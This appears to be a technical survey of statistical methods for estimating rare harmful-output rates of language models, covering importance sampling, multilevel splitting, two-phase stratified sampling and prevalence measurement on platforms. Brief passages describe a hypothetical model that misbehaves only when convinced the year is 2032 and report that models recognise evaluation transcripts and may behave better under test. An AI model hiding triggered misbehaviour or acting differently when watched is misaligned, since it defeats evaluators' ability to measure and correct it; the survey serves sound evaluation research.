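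Gaussian Logit Difference is a simple baseline. It fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then uses the fit to estimate the probability that the target's logit is the highest.

### The first ranking

To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$L = \frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

The loss depends only on the ratio of the true rate to the estimate, so a tenfold underestimate has the same loss whatever the true rate is. Underestimates have a larger loss than overestimates by the same factor, with 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss.

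Since the samplers often returned zero, Wu and Hilton first replaced each estimate $\hat p$ with $a\hat p^{\,c} + b$. For each method and distribution, they chose $a$, $b$ and $c$ to minimise the loss, excluding the token being scored. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
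| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, Markov chain | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess stands in for random sampling, which would return zero for nearly every target. The importance samplers did best on average, with the Markov chain ahead on the largest model. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on interactions between tokens. The ranking was less consistent on individual distributions, where Quadratic Logit Decomposition beat the Markov chain in 6 of 24 cases.

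A loss of 1.5 corresponds to an estimate nearly four times too low or eleven times too high. So even when the probability of every prompt could be computed, the best method gave little more than the order of magnitude.

Wu and Hilton still see a case for extrapolation, because a triggering prompt may be impossible to find. For example, a model might output the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code that nobody can feasibly reverse. No sampler could find an input that produces a chosen hash, but anyone can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. Hilton also gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when convinced that the year is 2032. Testers might never be able to convince it with fake newspaper articles.

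### Zero estimates and the choice of loss

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Nikita Parulekar and Anqi Liu of Johns Hopkins University object to the adjustment that Wu and Hilton made before scoring. Choosing a, b and c requires the true rates of other targets, which an evaluator would not have in practice. The adjustment also replaces every zero with the constant b. This hides the samplers' most serious failure, which is that they can be unbiased and still return zero in almost every run.

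Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero:

$$L = p^{\,\alpha-2}\int_p^{\hat p} (t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. With α = 2 and ε = 0, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. With α = 1.5, a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate give nearly equal losses, about 3.0 each.

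The loss is less consistent across targets when the estimate is zero. At α = 1.5, the loss for a zero is about $2\sqrt{p/\varepsilon} - 4$. With the value of ε that Parulekar and Liu use, that is about 30 for a target with a rate of 1 in a billion and 3,400 for one with a rate of 1 in 100,000. The average loss of a method that often returns zero therefore depends heavily on ε and on how many of its zeros are for the more common targets.

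### Multilevel splitting

Parulekar and Liu also introduce a new estimator, which adapts a technique from the 1950s called multilevel splitting. Suppose an event occurs when a score S reaches a threshold L*. Instead of waiting for that to happen, the method sets a series of rising levels $L_1 < \dots < L_K = L^*$ and uses

$$P(S \ge L^*) = P(S \ge L_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K} P(S \ge L_k \mid S \ge L_{k-1}).$$

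If half of the inputs that reach each level also reach the next, an event with probability 1 in a billion takes about 30 levels. Each factor is easy to estimate. The adaptive version, which Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, analyse, chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw N inputs at random and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level at a chosen quantile of the scores, such as the median, and discard the inputs below it.
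3. Copy survivors at random until there are N inputs again.
4. Change each copy by a random walk that follows the original distribution but rejects any step that falls below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches L*, then multiply the survival shares.

Suppose that a share α of the inputs survives each level (this α is unrelated to the one in the loss) and that the random walks produce independent inputs. Each estimated factor then has a relative variance of $(1-\alpha)/(\alpha N)$. For large N these add up, so the relative variance of the product is about $K(1-\alpha)/(\alpha N)$, where $K = \ln p/\ln\alpha$ is the number of levels. As the levels get closer together, this approaches $\ln(1/p)/N$, the limit given in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015). For a rate of 1 in a billion, a relative error of 10% takes about 2,100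 inputs, each moved many times, compared with 100 billion draws for random sampling.

Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset prove in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014) that the adaptive estimate is unbiased when the fresh inputs are independent. Cérou and Guyader show that the variance increases when the walks do not fully separate the copies. They also show that, in large samples, choosing levels adaptively is as precise as using the best fixed levels.

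With a survival share of 10%, the levels fall at the 90th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles of the score, where an evaluator might also place the boundaries between quantile strata. In a stratified test, the evaluator knows each stratum's weight from counting scores and uses a judge to measure its failure rate. In splitting, the score defines the event, so the failures are exactly the inputs above the last level, and the evaluator has to estimate the weight of that top stratum.

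Stratification can use only the inputs in its pool, whereas splitting makes new high-scoring inputs by altering old ones. A pool of a million prompts contains 1,000 above the 99.9th percentile but only one in the top millionth. Splitting requires knowing how much more or less probable each alteration makes an input, and computing the score again after every step. It also discards low-scoring inputs early, so it can miss failures that could be reached only from them. A stratified test keeps some draws in every stratum.

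*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and Teh, 2018) adapted splitting to estimate how often random inputs make a neural network violate a given property. The method changes the inputs directly, which is difficult with text because there are no small steps between one word and another.

### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu avoid this difficulty by changing the activations instead of the text. They fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the final activations from 65,536 random prompts, then run splitting on that distribution with 2,000 sets of activations at a time. The score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target has the highest logit when the score reaches zero. The walk uses the fitted distribution, so the method does not need D(x).

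They tested it on Wu and Hilton's models and prompt distributions without adjusting any estimates. The table gives average losses, which are comparable only within a row.

| Loss | Layers | Independent tokens | Markov chain | Quadratic Logit Decomposition | Activation splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal penalties (α = 1.5) | 1 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| | 2 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| | 4 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
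| Underestimates cost more (α = 2) | 1 | 84,000 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
| | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,000 | 20,500 |
| | 4 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 860 | 4,500 |

The importance samplers ranked highest in Wu and Hilton's comparison but now come last by a wide margin. Most of the reversal probably comes from applying the full penalty to their estimates of zero. Parulekar and Liu also improved the results of Quadratic Logit Decomposition by fixing a bug in its public code.

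Which of the other two methods is better depends on how underestimates and overestimates are penalized. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets, which helps it when underestimates are penalized more. Activation splitting's estimates are closer to the true rates on average but sometimes far too low. With equal penalties, activation splitting does clearly better on two models, and it would do better on the third without the hexadecimal prompts, which account for two thirds of its total loss there. Its advantage is greatest for rare targets. For targets with rates above about 1 in 2 million, Quadratic Logit Decomposition does better on the two larger models.

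Very little of the error in activation splitting comes from the splitting itself. By the formula above, the relative error for a rate of 1 in a billion should be about 13%, and repeated runs on the same target usually agreed to within about 25%. But the error varied between targets by factors of 5 to more than 1,000. An evaluator who repeated the test to check it would therefore get similar but wrong estimates.

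Parulekar and Liu trace the worst underestimates to the fitted distribution. In a check on 12 targets with hexadecimal prompts, 8% of estimates were at least a thousand times too low with the heavy-tailed distribution, compared with 92% with a normal distribution. Some extreme activations may also be impossible for any prompt to produce. The method takes 300 to 400 times as long as Quadratic Logit Decomposition, and three to seven times as long as the importance samplers.

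The reference rates have errors too. A target with a rate of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so its reference rate has a relative error of 48%.

### What real prompts lack

An evaluator who has only a pool of real prompts cannot compute how much less likely a prompt becomes when one word changes, so neither importance sampler would work. Wu and Hilton suggest using prompts written by a generative model. A language model assigns a probability to every text it writes, so the weights could be computed exactly, but the estimate would apply to that model's prompts instead of the users'. Evaluators can also use splitting when the prompt is fixed and the output is random, as *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* does.

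Harm is harder to define than a target token. A target's logit shows how close the model came to producing it, so both the samplers and the splitting method can use the logit to move toward inputs that make the target more likely. A judge's verdict on a long answer provides no such graded signal. Wu and Hilton point out that a formal definition can still be broad, for example whether GPT-4 answers yes when asked if some code contains bugs.

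The extrapolation methods are the most likely to carry over because they need only a sample of prompts. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* says that both of its extrapolation methods would work unchanged on other prompt distributions. If the judge is a language model that ends with yes or no, an evaluator could in principle treat the system and judge as one model and extrapolate from the judge's last activations. Ten thousand judged prompts would give 100 million combinations. Neither Wu and Hilton nor Parulekar and Liu tried this, and the independence assumption already caused large errors in models with at most four layers.

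In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) replace sampling with a calculation of how the means, covariances and higher-order statistics of the activations change from layer to layer. They study simple networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would need, they estimated probabilities as low as 1 in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%. An event that rare would be missing from 5,695 samples 99% of the time. The method requires an exact mathematical description of the inputs, and Wu and colleagues list handling distributions known only through samples as an open problem.

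## When the prompt distribution is known only through a sample

The three-stratum example has so far assumed a pool of logged prompts so large that chance has no effect on its contents. In a smaller pool, chance affects both the stratum weights, which come from counting scores, and the prompts available for testing, because another week's log would contain different prompts.

### Three states of knowledge

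The estimates an evaluator can make depend on how much they know about the prompt distribution D. Wu and Hilton could compute the probability of every prompt, so they could generate new prompts and weight them exactly until they ran out of compute.

A company might instead know the distribution of scores but not of prompts. Suppose it runs a small classifier on every message, keeps a tally of the scores, and deletes all the text except a small random sample. The tally gives the stratum weights almost exactly, but the company can estimate the stratum rates only from the prompts it kept.

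An outside auditor who receives 100,000 logged prompts must estimate both the stratum weights and the harmful-output rates from those same prompts.

### The pool's rate and the deployment rate

Importance sampling from a pool only partly solves the problem of the unknown D(x). The evaluator treats the pool as the whole distribution, so each of its N prompts has probability 1/N. If the evaluator draws prompt i with probability $q_i$, its importance weight is exactly $1/(Nq_i)$. The $q_i$ cancels in the expectation, so the expected value of a weighted verdict is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i r(x_i)$, the failure rate in the pool. The weights correct only for the evaluator's choice of prompts from the pool, so the sampling error in the pool itself remains.

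Suppose each prompt always gets the same verdict. In the three-stratum example, a pool of 100,000 prompts contains 22.7 failing prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 4.8. If a pool contains 30 failing prompts, its failure rate is 0.0003, which is 32% above the deployment rate. An evaluator who tested every prompt in that pool would get exactly 0.0003.

For some purposes the pool's rate is the right target. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compare ways of choosing which answers from language models people should judge. They want to recover the result that judging every answer in a fixed set would give. Their estimate weights each stratum by $N_h/N$, where $N_h$ is the number of items in stratum h. Its mean squared error is

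$$\sum_h \left(\frac{N_h}{N}\right)^2 S_h^2\left(\frac{1}{n_h}-\frac{1}{N_h}\right),$$

where $S_h^2$ is the variance of the human judgments in the stratum. The error falls to zero when people have judged everything.

The size of the improvement depends on which rate is being estimated. Liu and colleagues study a system called RTR-2, which answered 1,000 questions, and use 250 human labels to estimate how many of its answers the cited evidence supports. Dividing the answers into ten strata by score, and using the scores to allocate the labels, cut the squared error about 5.4-fold compared with random sampling. But if the 1,000 questions were themselves a random sample from a larger stream, and the goal were to estimate the rate in that stream, the same design would cut the squared error only 2.6-fold, because the choice of which answers to label doesn't affect the error from sampling the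 questions.

The same applies to the tests in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, which also draw from finite pools. The breast cancer pool contains seven errors, so even if every case in it were labeled, the estimate of the error rate among future patients would have a relative error of about 38%.

### The variance of a two-phase estimate

Statisticians call this design two-phase sampling, or double sampling. In the first phase, the evaluator collects a large random sample and computes a score for each member. In the second, the evaluator runs the costly measurement on a stratified part of it. The estimate is

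$$\hat p = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat p_h.$$

Its variance as an estimate of the deployment rate follows in three steps, if the evaluator tests each prompt at most once:

1. The tested prompts in stratum h are a random choice from prompts that arrived at random, so they behave like $n_h$ independent draws from deployment prompts in that stratum. Given the counts $N_h$, the estimate therefore has mean $\sum_h (N_h/N)\,p_h$ and variance $\sum_h (N_h/N)^2\,p_h(1-p_h)/n_h$.
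2. The mean in step 1 varies from pool to pool. If we replace each prompt in the pool by the failure rate of its stratum, this mean is the average of N independent values. Its variance is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_h W_h(p_h-p)^2$.
3. Adding the two parts, and using $W_h$ in place of $N_h/N$ in the first, gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) \approx \sum_h \frac{W_h^2\,p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_h W_h(p_h-p)^2.$$

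The first term is the ordinary variance of a stratified estimate. The second is the variance between strata, divided by N. It appears because the stratum weights are estimated from a pool rather than known.

*CPU Simulation Using Two-Phase Stratified Sampling* (Ekman, 2026) gives the same formula in a study of predicting a processor's speed from a few short pieces of a program. It also gives a version whose added term is the whole population variance divided by the size of the first sample. That version counts the variation within strata twice, which would raise the relative error in the example below from 27% to 34%.

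Splitting the variance differently separates the error of the pool from the error of testing only part of it:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \sum_h W_h^2\,p_h(1-p_h)\left(\frac{1}{n_h}-\frac{1}{W_hN}\right).$$

The first term is the variance that would remain if the evaluator tested the whole pool. The second is the error that Liu and colleagues measure.

### The example with a pool of 100,000

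Suppose the evaluator has 100,000 prompts and can label only 10,000 of them. The pool contains about 90,000 prompts from the bottom stratum, 9,000 from the middle and 1,000 from the top. Neyman allocation assigns 2,537 tests to the top stratum, more than the pool can supply. The evaluator's best option is to label all 1,000 top-stratum prompts and divide the other 9,000 tests between the lower strata in the Neyman proportions, with 6,219 in the bottom stratum and 2,781 in the middle.

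| Source of variance | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom stratum, 6,219 tests | 1.30 × 10⁻⁹ | 34% |
| Middle stratum, 2,781 tests | 0.58 × 10⁻⁹ | 15% |
| Top stratum, 1,000 tests | 1.96 × 10⁻⁹ | 50% |
| Counting the weights in the pool | 0.04 × 10⁻⁹ | 1% |
| Total | 3.88 × 10⁻⁹ | 100% |

The relative error is about 27%, compared with 24% if the pool were unlimited. Nearly all of the difference comes from the shortage of high-scoring prompts. Labelling the whole pool would reduce the error only to 21% and take ten times as many tests.

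The 27% error combines a 21% error from the pool being only a sample with an error of about 18% from testing only a tenth of its prompts (their squares add). An evaluator who applied the formula for a fixed pool would report only the 18%.

Drawing from the pool with replacement is worse. If the evaluator made 10,000 draws in the Neyman proportions, the 2,537 draws from the top stratum would include only about 921 different prompts. If each prompt always received the same verdict, the repeats would add no information. The true relative error would be 32%, but the usual formula for independent draws would give 24%.

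The next table shows how the pool's size affects the error. Each row uses the best allocation that the pool allows.

| Pool size | Prompts in top stratum | Failing prompts expected in pool | Relative error, 10,000 labels | Relative error, all labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.3 | 66% | 66% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 6.8 | 40% | 38% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 23 | 27% | 21% |
| 300,000 | 3,000 | 68 | 24% | 12% |
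| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 227 | 24% | 7% |

Until the pool reaches about 250,000 prompts, the evaluator gains precision by collecting and scoring more prompts, even with the same number of labels. Beyond that size, the pool contains enough high-scoring prompts for the full Neyman allocation, and only more labels improve precision.

The allocation gives the same threshold. The top stratum has 1% of the prompts but should get 25% of the tests, so the pool must be at least 25 times as large as the labelled sample. Minimising the two-term variance formula for a fixed budget does not include this constraint. If scoring a prompt costs a thousandth as much as labelling it, that calculation gives a pool about 11 times the size of the labelled sample. A pool of that size is enough to estimate the weights, but it has fewer than half the prompts required in the top stratum.

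### What knowing the score distribution is worth

If the auditor in the example could also see the company's tally of all its scores, the stratum weights would be exact. The last term in the variance would then disappear, lowering the variance by about 1%.

The gain is small because the score explains little of the variation in verdicts. The variance term that disappears equals R² times p(1 − p)/N, where R² is the share of that variation the score explains. Since the total variance is at least p(1 − p)/N, knowing the score distribution can reduce it by at most a fraction R². In the example, R² is 1.7%, so the reduction would be 1.7% even if the auditor labelled the whole pool.

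The stratum weights are also uncertain, but this adds little error. The top stratum's share of a pool of 100,000 has a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points, or 3% of its true value. Since that stratum contains 88% of the harm, the error in its weight contributes a relative error of about 3% to the estimate. Errors combine as squares, so this 3% is negligible beside 27%. Cutting at the pool's own 99th percentile does not avoid this error. The top stratum would then contain exactly 1% of the pool, but the share of deployment prompts above the cut would be uncertain by the same 3%.

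Knowing the score distribution helps much more with the very sharp score described earlier, where the top 0.02% of prompts always fail and R² is 88%. A pool of 100,000 contains about 20 such prompts, so estimating their frequency in deployment from that count has a relative error of 22%. With 10,000 labels, exact weights would cut the variance by 43% and the relative error from 30% to 23%. With the whole pool labelled, they would cut the variance by 88%.

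A developer with a moderate score therefore has little reason to collect a more accurate score distribution for its own sake. Keeping more high-scoring prompts would help much more. If the company in the second state of knowledge kept every prompt above the 99th percentile for testing, along with the random sample and the tally, the top stratum would no longer run short of prompts.

### The limit set by the pool

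Suppose again that each prompt has a fixed verdict. Even unlimited testing can reveal only which K of the pool's N prompts fail. The resulting estimate, K/N, is the one that simple random sampling would give with N tests, so its relative error is about $1/\sqrt{Np}$.

Stratification and oversampling can bring the evaluator close to this limit with far fewer than N tests, but they cannot go below it. Exact stratum weights lower it by a factor of $\sqrt{1-R^2}$. That matters for the sharp score, where the limit falls from 21% to 7%, but hardly at all in the three-stratum example. (If the same prompt can get different verdicts, repeated runs may lower the error further.)

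A pool of 100,000 prompts cannot measure a failure rate of one in a million. It contains 0.1 failing prompts on average. About 90% of such pools contain none, and the evaluator would then report zero even after testing every prompt. A pool with one failing prompt has a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times the true rate. Across pools, the relative standard error is 316%, and reducing it to 10% would take a pool of 100 million prompts.

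Running the same pool again cannot remove the error either. An evaluator might reuse one scored pool for every new version of a model to avoid collecting and scoring new prompts. If the pool happens to contain too many failing prompts of some kind, every version's estimate may be too high. Averaging the estimates would correct this only if each came from a fresh pool.

Reusing the pool does help when comparing versions. Suppose a new version fixes half of the failing prompts in the example and creates no new failures. With two separate pools of 100,000 prompts, both fully labelled, the estimated improvement would have a relative error of about 51%. Using one shared pool would reduce that to about 30%, because failures shared by both versions cancel out in the difference.

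Ekman's study shows how reusing a first phase can justify the computing time it takes. He simulated between 915 and 6,861 pieces of each of ten benchmark programs on a baseline processor design and recorded 38 measurements per piece, such as how often the processor had to wait for data. He grouped the pieces into strata by these measurements and used the strata to choose 20 pieces for testing six faster designs. The largest error for any program was 3%. The industry's standard method, which also used 20 pieces but grouped them by the sections of code they executed, had errors of up to 60%.

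The first phase of that study took a lot of computation because it needed full simulations, but its results came from an earlier version of the thing being measured and so predicted the later versions well. Ekman estimates that strata based on these measurements cut the required sample size about 12.5-fold, compared with 3.5-fold for strata based on the code alone. An AI evaluator could likewise score prompts by how an earlier model answered them. A graded measure of how close each answer came to being harmful would be more useful than a single verdict, which would be the same for nearly every prompt when the harm is rare.

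### O'Neill's approximation from sampled values

O'Neill faces a version of the pool problem when the quantile function is too difficult to compute. He assumes that the density is known up to a constant. A Markov chain, a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its probability, can then generate as many values as the user is willing to compute. To choose n values, he proceeds as follows:

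1. Generate nr values from the chain, where r is a whole number.
2. Sort them and cut the list into n blocks of r values each.
3. Draw one value at random from each block.

The blocks now come from the sample's quantiles instead of the true ones. O'Neill works out the resulting error on the assumption that the chain's values behave like independent draws. For the value nearest the true quantile φ, the mean squared error of its percentile is approximately

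$$\frac{\phi(1-\phi)}{nr} + \frac{1}{12n^2}.$$

The first term is the error in the quantiles of a random sample of size nr, and the second is the error of the exact method. If r stays fixed while n grows, the first term dominates and the error falls only as 1/n, so the method loses its n⁻² rate. To keep that rate, r must grow at least in proportion to n, and to make the first term negligible, it must grow faster than n. O'Neill says the error has the same form as with exact quantiles, but that is true only when r is very large.

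With n = 100, the percentile of a value near the median has a typical error of 0.3 percentage points under the exact method. With r = 10 the error is 1.6 points, and with r = 300 it is 0.4. Setting r = 300 requires 30,000 values from the chain to produce a sample of 100.

Estimating an average requires an even larger r. By the law of total variance, the variance of the average includes σ²/(nr), the variance of the mean of all nr values. For a smooth function, the remaining variance falls as n⁻³, so r must grow as fast as n² to preserve that rate. For the mean of a uniform distribution, with n = 100 and r = 10, the variance is about a thousand times that of the exact method, but still only about a tenth that of 100 independent draws.

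O'Neill recommends running the simulation with a larger r to improve accuracy, but an evaluator with a fixed pool cannot do that. If the pool has 100,000 prompts and the labelled sample has 10,000, then r is 10. For a yes-or-no verdict, this limit has little effect on the convergence rate, because variation among prompts with the same score already prevents convergence faster than 1/n.

### Two-phase sampling in structural engineering

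Engineers use two-phase sampling to estimate how often a building would fail in extreme conditions. Xu and Spence (2025), in *Adaptive Machine Learning-Driven Multi-Fidelity Stratified Sampling*, start from generalised stratified sampling, which Arunachalam and Spence developed for problems where no single input explains the failures. The engineer stratifies by an intermediate quantity that takes little computation and is closely related to failure. This quantity has the same role as a prompt's score.

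Xu and Spence's case study is a 37-storey steel frame in a ten-minute storm with a mean wind speed of 60 metres per second at the top of the frame. The slow model simulates permanent bending and the onset of fatigue in the steel. The fast model treats the frame as perfectly elastic and computes the bending force at its base. Xu and Spence ran the fast model on 6,000,000 simulated storms and divided them into ten strata by that force. The top stratum had a probability of 0.001 and contained 5,999 storms.

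They then ran the computationally intensive model on 150 storms from each stratum, 1,500 in all, and estimated the probability that certain floors would move further than a set distance, such as 5 metres for the top floor. The four estimates ranged from 4.0 to 7.6 in 10,000, with relative errors of 9% to 13%. Simple random sampling would need about 88,000 to 172,000 runs for the same precision. Some of this reduction in runs may come from a smoothing step, which replaces the yes-or-no outcome near the threshold with a number between 0 and 1.

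The first phase contributes almost nothing to these errors, because with 6,000,000 storms and probabilities of this size, the limit $1/\sqrt{Np}$ is at most about 2%. To estimate a stratum probability near $10^{-m}$ with a relative error of 10%, Xu and Spence recommend generating $10^{m+2}$ samples in the first phase, so that about 100 fall in the stratum.

For a rare harm, this rule gives a pool that is much too small, because it covers only the weights and the evaluator also needs enough prompts in the top stratum to test. Under the rule, 10,000 prompts are enough to estimate the weight of a 1% stratum. In the three-stratum example, about two of the 100 prompts in that stratum would fail, so the estimate of its failure rate would have a relative error of 70%.

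To run the compute-intensive model even fewer times, Xu and Spence train a neural network to imitate it with one ten-thousandth of the computation. In each stratum, they average the network's predictions over many storms and correct the result using a few storms on which they have run both models. The correction keeps the estimate unbiased even if the network is wrong. They used 130 runs of the original model for training and 110 for the estimate, along with about 40,000 runs of the network. They report a 6.15-fold saving in computation over the 1,500 runs.

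That saving comes from a formula that uses a correlation of 0.96 between the two models' peak movements, not from repeating the two methods and comparing their errors. The correlation between their failures could be much weaker, since two models can agree closely on the size of a movement and still disagree on whether it crosses a threshold. The four estimates with the network were 17% to 25% lower than those from the 1,500 runs. Given the reported errors, the largest of these gaps is about 2.4 standard errors, but the four comparisons share the same runs, so they are not independent evidence.

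Liu and colleagues tested a related correction on human judgments of language models, using the scores themselves as predictions. After they divided the answers into ten score strata, the best possible linear correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%, because the strata already captured most of the information in the score. The neural network added more information because it predicted the response to each storm in detail, while the strata used only one number per storm.

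Unlike an AI evaluator, the engineers can also enlarge their pool whenever they need more cases from a rare stratum, because they wrote the model that generates the storms.

### Platforms that score everything

Social media companies estimate a rate much like p, the share of views that go to content that breaks a rule. They call it prevalence. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run every day for more than a year. It works in four steps:

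1. List every item that received at least one view that day, with its number of views $C_j$ and a risk score $s_j$ from an existing safety model.
2. Draw items with probability $q_j$ proportional to $C_j(s_j+\varepsilon)$. The small constant ε gives every item a chance of selection.
3. Have a language model judge each sampled item against the written policy, giving $Y_j = 1$ for a violation and 0 otherwise.
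4. Estimate the prevalence as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_j C_jY_j/q_j}{\sum_j C_j/q_j},$$

where both sums run over the sampled items.

The list in step 1 covers the whole day, so it is the full population, not a sample. The draw probabilities are exact, and the estimate has no pool error as a measure of what users saw that day, though it would have some if used to forecast other days.

Across three policy areas, weighting by the risk score produced 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations per label as weighting by views alone. These figures do not show how much precision improved, because using the score also makes the weights of the sampled items vary more. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues where 0.5% of items broke the rule, using the score raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, which corresponds to a 3.4-fold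 cut in variance.

They also varied how strongly the draws favoured high scores. Squaring the score narrowed the interval by a further 15% or so, but raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. In theory, sampling for rare outcomes should be in proportion to the square root of the failure rate. The benefit from squaring is consistent with this because the simulated scores were not probabilities. The odds of a violation rose roughly as the 4.5th power of s/(1 − s), so the square root of the failure rate rose even faster than the square of the score.

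When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated score less accurate, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the intervals widened by 27% and then by 63%. A platform can therefore replace its safety model without creating a false trend in the estimates, as long as it records the new draw probabilities.

Pinterest labels a new sample of between 10,000 and 100,000 items per policy each day. If the daily errors are independent, the standard error of a seven-day average is smaller than that of a single day's estimate by a factor of √7. Dobi and colleagues report that in one policy area with 10,000 labels a day, they can typically detect a 5% change from one week to the next. By their formula, that implies a daily relative error of about 3.4%, compared with 24% for the same number of labels in the three-stratum example. They keep the prevalence confidential, but violations in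 that area are probably much more common than 1 in 4,400, or the safety model is much better at finding them. They say the daily intervals are still wide for very rare violations.

YouTube has used a similar method since at least 2019. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, reports that the method more than tripled the number of violating videos in the sample and narrowed the confidence intervals by over 30%, which about halves the variance. YouTube post-stratifies its estimate. Its analysts draw videos at random with score-based probabilities, divide the number of violations in each score group by the number of videos they actually reviewed there, and weight the resulting rate by the group's known share of uploads or views.

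Post-stratification uses the known score distribution after sampling instead of before it. For rare violations it barely changes the variance, for the same reason that exact weights save so little in the example. It helps most when some reviews are missing. Suppose reviewers check the highest-scoring videos first, to remove harmful ones quickly, and have not finished when the analysts compute the estimate. High-scoring videos are then overrepresented among those reviewed, and an estimate that divides by the total number of reviews is biased. Post-stratification removes this bias if, among videos with the same score, harmful ones are no more likely than others to be missing.

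Very rare violations are hard to measure even with a complete list. Meta reports ranges for common violations, such as 18 to 20 in every 10,000 views for adult nudity, but only upper limits for the rarest kinds, because a precise figure would take too many samples.

A large AI provider could be in the same position. At ChatGPT's reported volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about 2,500 times a day, so a full day's log would allow a relative error as low as about 2%. The obstacle would be labelling. If the failures were spread over the scores as in the three-stratum example, reaching a relative error of even 24% would take about 2.3 million labels.

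## When test prompts do not come from deployment

A pool of 100,000 prompts has too few high-scoring ones to test, so evaluators often fill the top strata from elsewhere. Some of the added prompts come from red teams, who try to provoke failures, some from language models, and some from real conversations that an earlier model handled badly. Anthropic, for example, gives new versions of its Claude model part of a real conversation in which an earlier version was sycophantic. It also writes synthetic messages about suicide and self-harm to test single replies. These prompts help find failures, but they can badly distort an estimate of the target rate.

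### The bias within strata

Call the distribution that the test prompts come from the test source, and let $t_h$ be its failure rate in stratum h. If the evaluator weights the results by $W_h$ as before, the estimate has expectation $\sum_h W_h t_h$. Subtracting the target rate gives

$$\text{bias} = \sum_h W_h\,(t_h - p_h).$$

The weights correct for how many test prompts fall in each stratum, but not for differences between test and deployment prompts within a stratum. If the two kinds of prompt fail at different rates in any stratum, the estimate is biased unless the errors in different strata cancel.

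Medical researchers face the same problem when the patients in a trial differ from those a doctor wants to treat. *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues, 2019) defines a bias function as the difference in average outcome between trial participants and other patients with the same measured characteristics. The total bias is the average of this function over the target population. The formula above is the same, but uses strata in place of characteristics.

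Suppose that in the three-stratum example, red-team prompts in the top stratum fail 10% of the time instead of 2%. The estimate then averages 0.001027, about 4.5 times the true rate. It also looks more precise, because the tests produce more failures. With 10,000 tests in the Neyman proportions used earlier, its relative standard error is 7% instead of 24%. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 in 1,140 to 1 in 850, while the true rate is 1 in 4,400. More tests would narrow the interval without correcting the bias.

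Mixing red-team prompts with the pool's prompts reduces the bias but does not remove it. If the evaluator added 1,537 red-team prompts to the pool's 1,000 top-stratum prompts to reach the full Neyman allocation, the combined failure rate in that stratum would be 6.8% and the estimate would be 3.1 times too high. Using only the pool's prompts would give an unbiased estimate with a relative error of 27%.

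Small differences in failure rate matter more in the bottom stratum because of its large weight. If synthetic prompts there failed once in 1,000 tests instead of once in 100,000, the estimate would rise by 0.00089, which is more than the red-team prompts add in the top stratum.

Test prompts can also produce failures less often than real ones, for instance if a model recognises a test and behaves better. Williams and colleagues had a model classify transcripts as real use or evaluation. It labelled 99% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of those from real traffic.

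### The same model on test prompts and real traffic

Williams and colleagues also report how often the same models failed on real traffic and on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4.

| Kind of output | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Failures per 100,000 real turns | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
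| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | |

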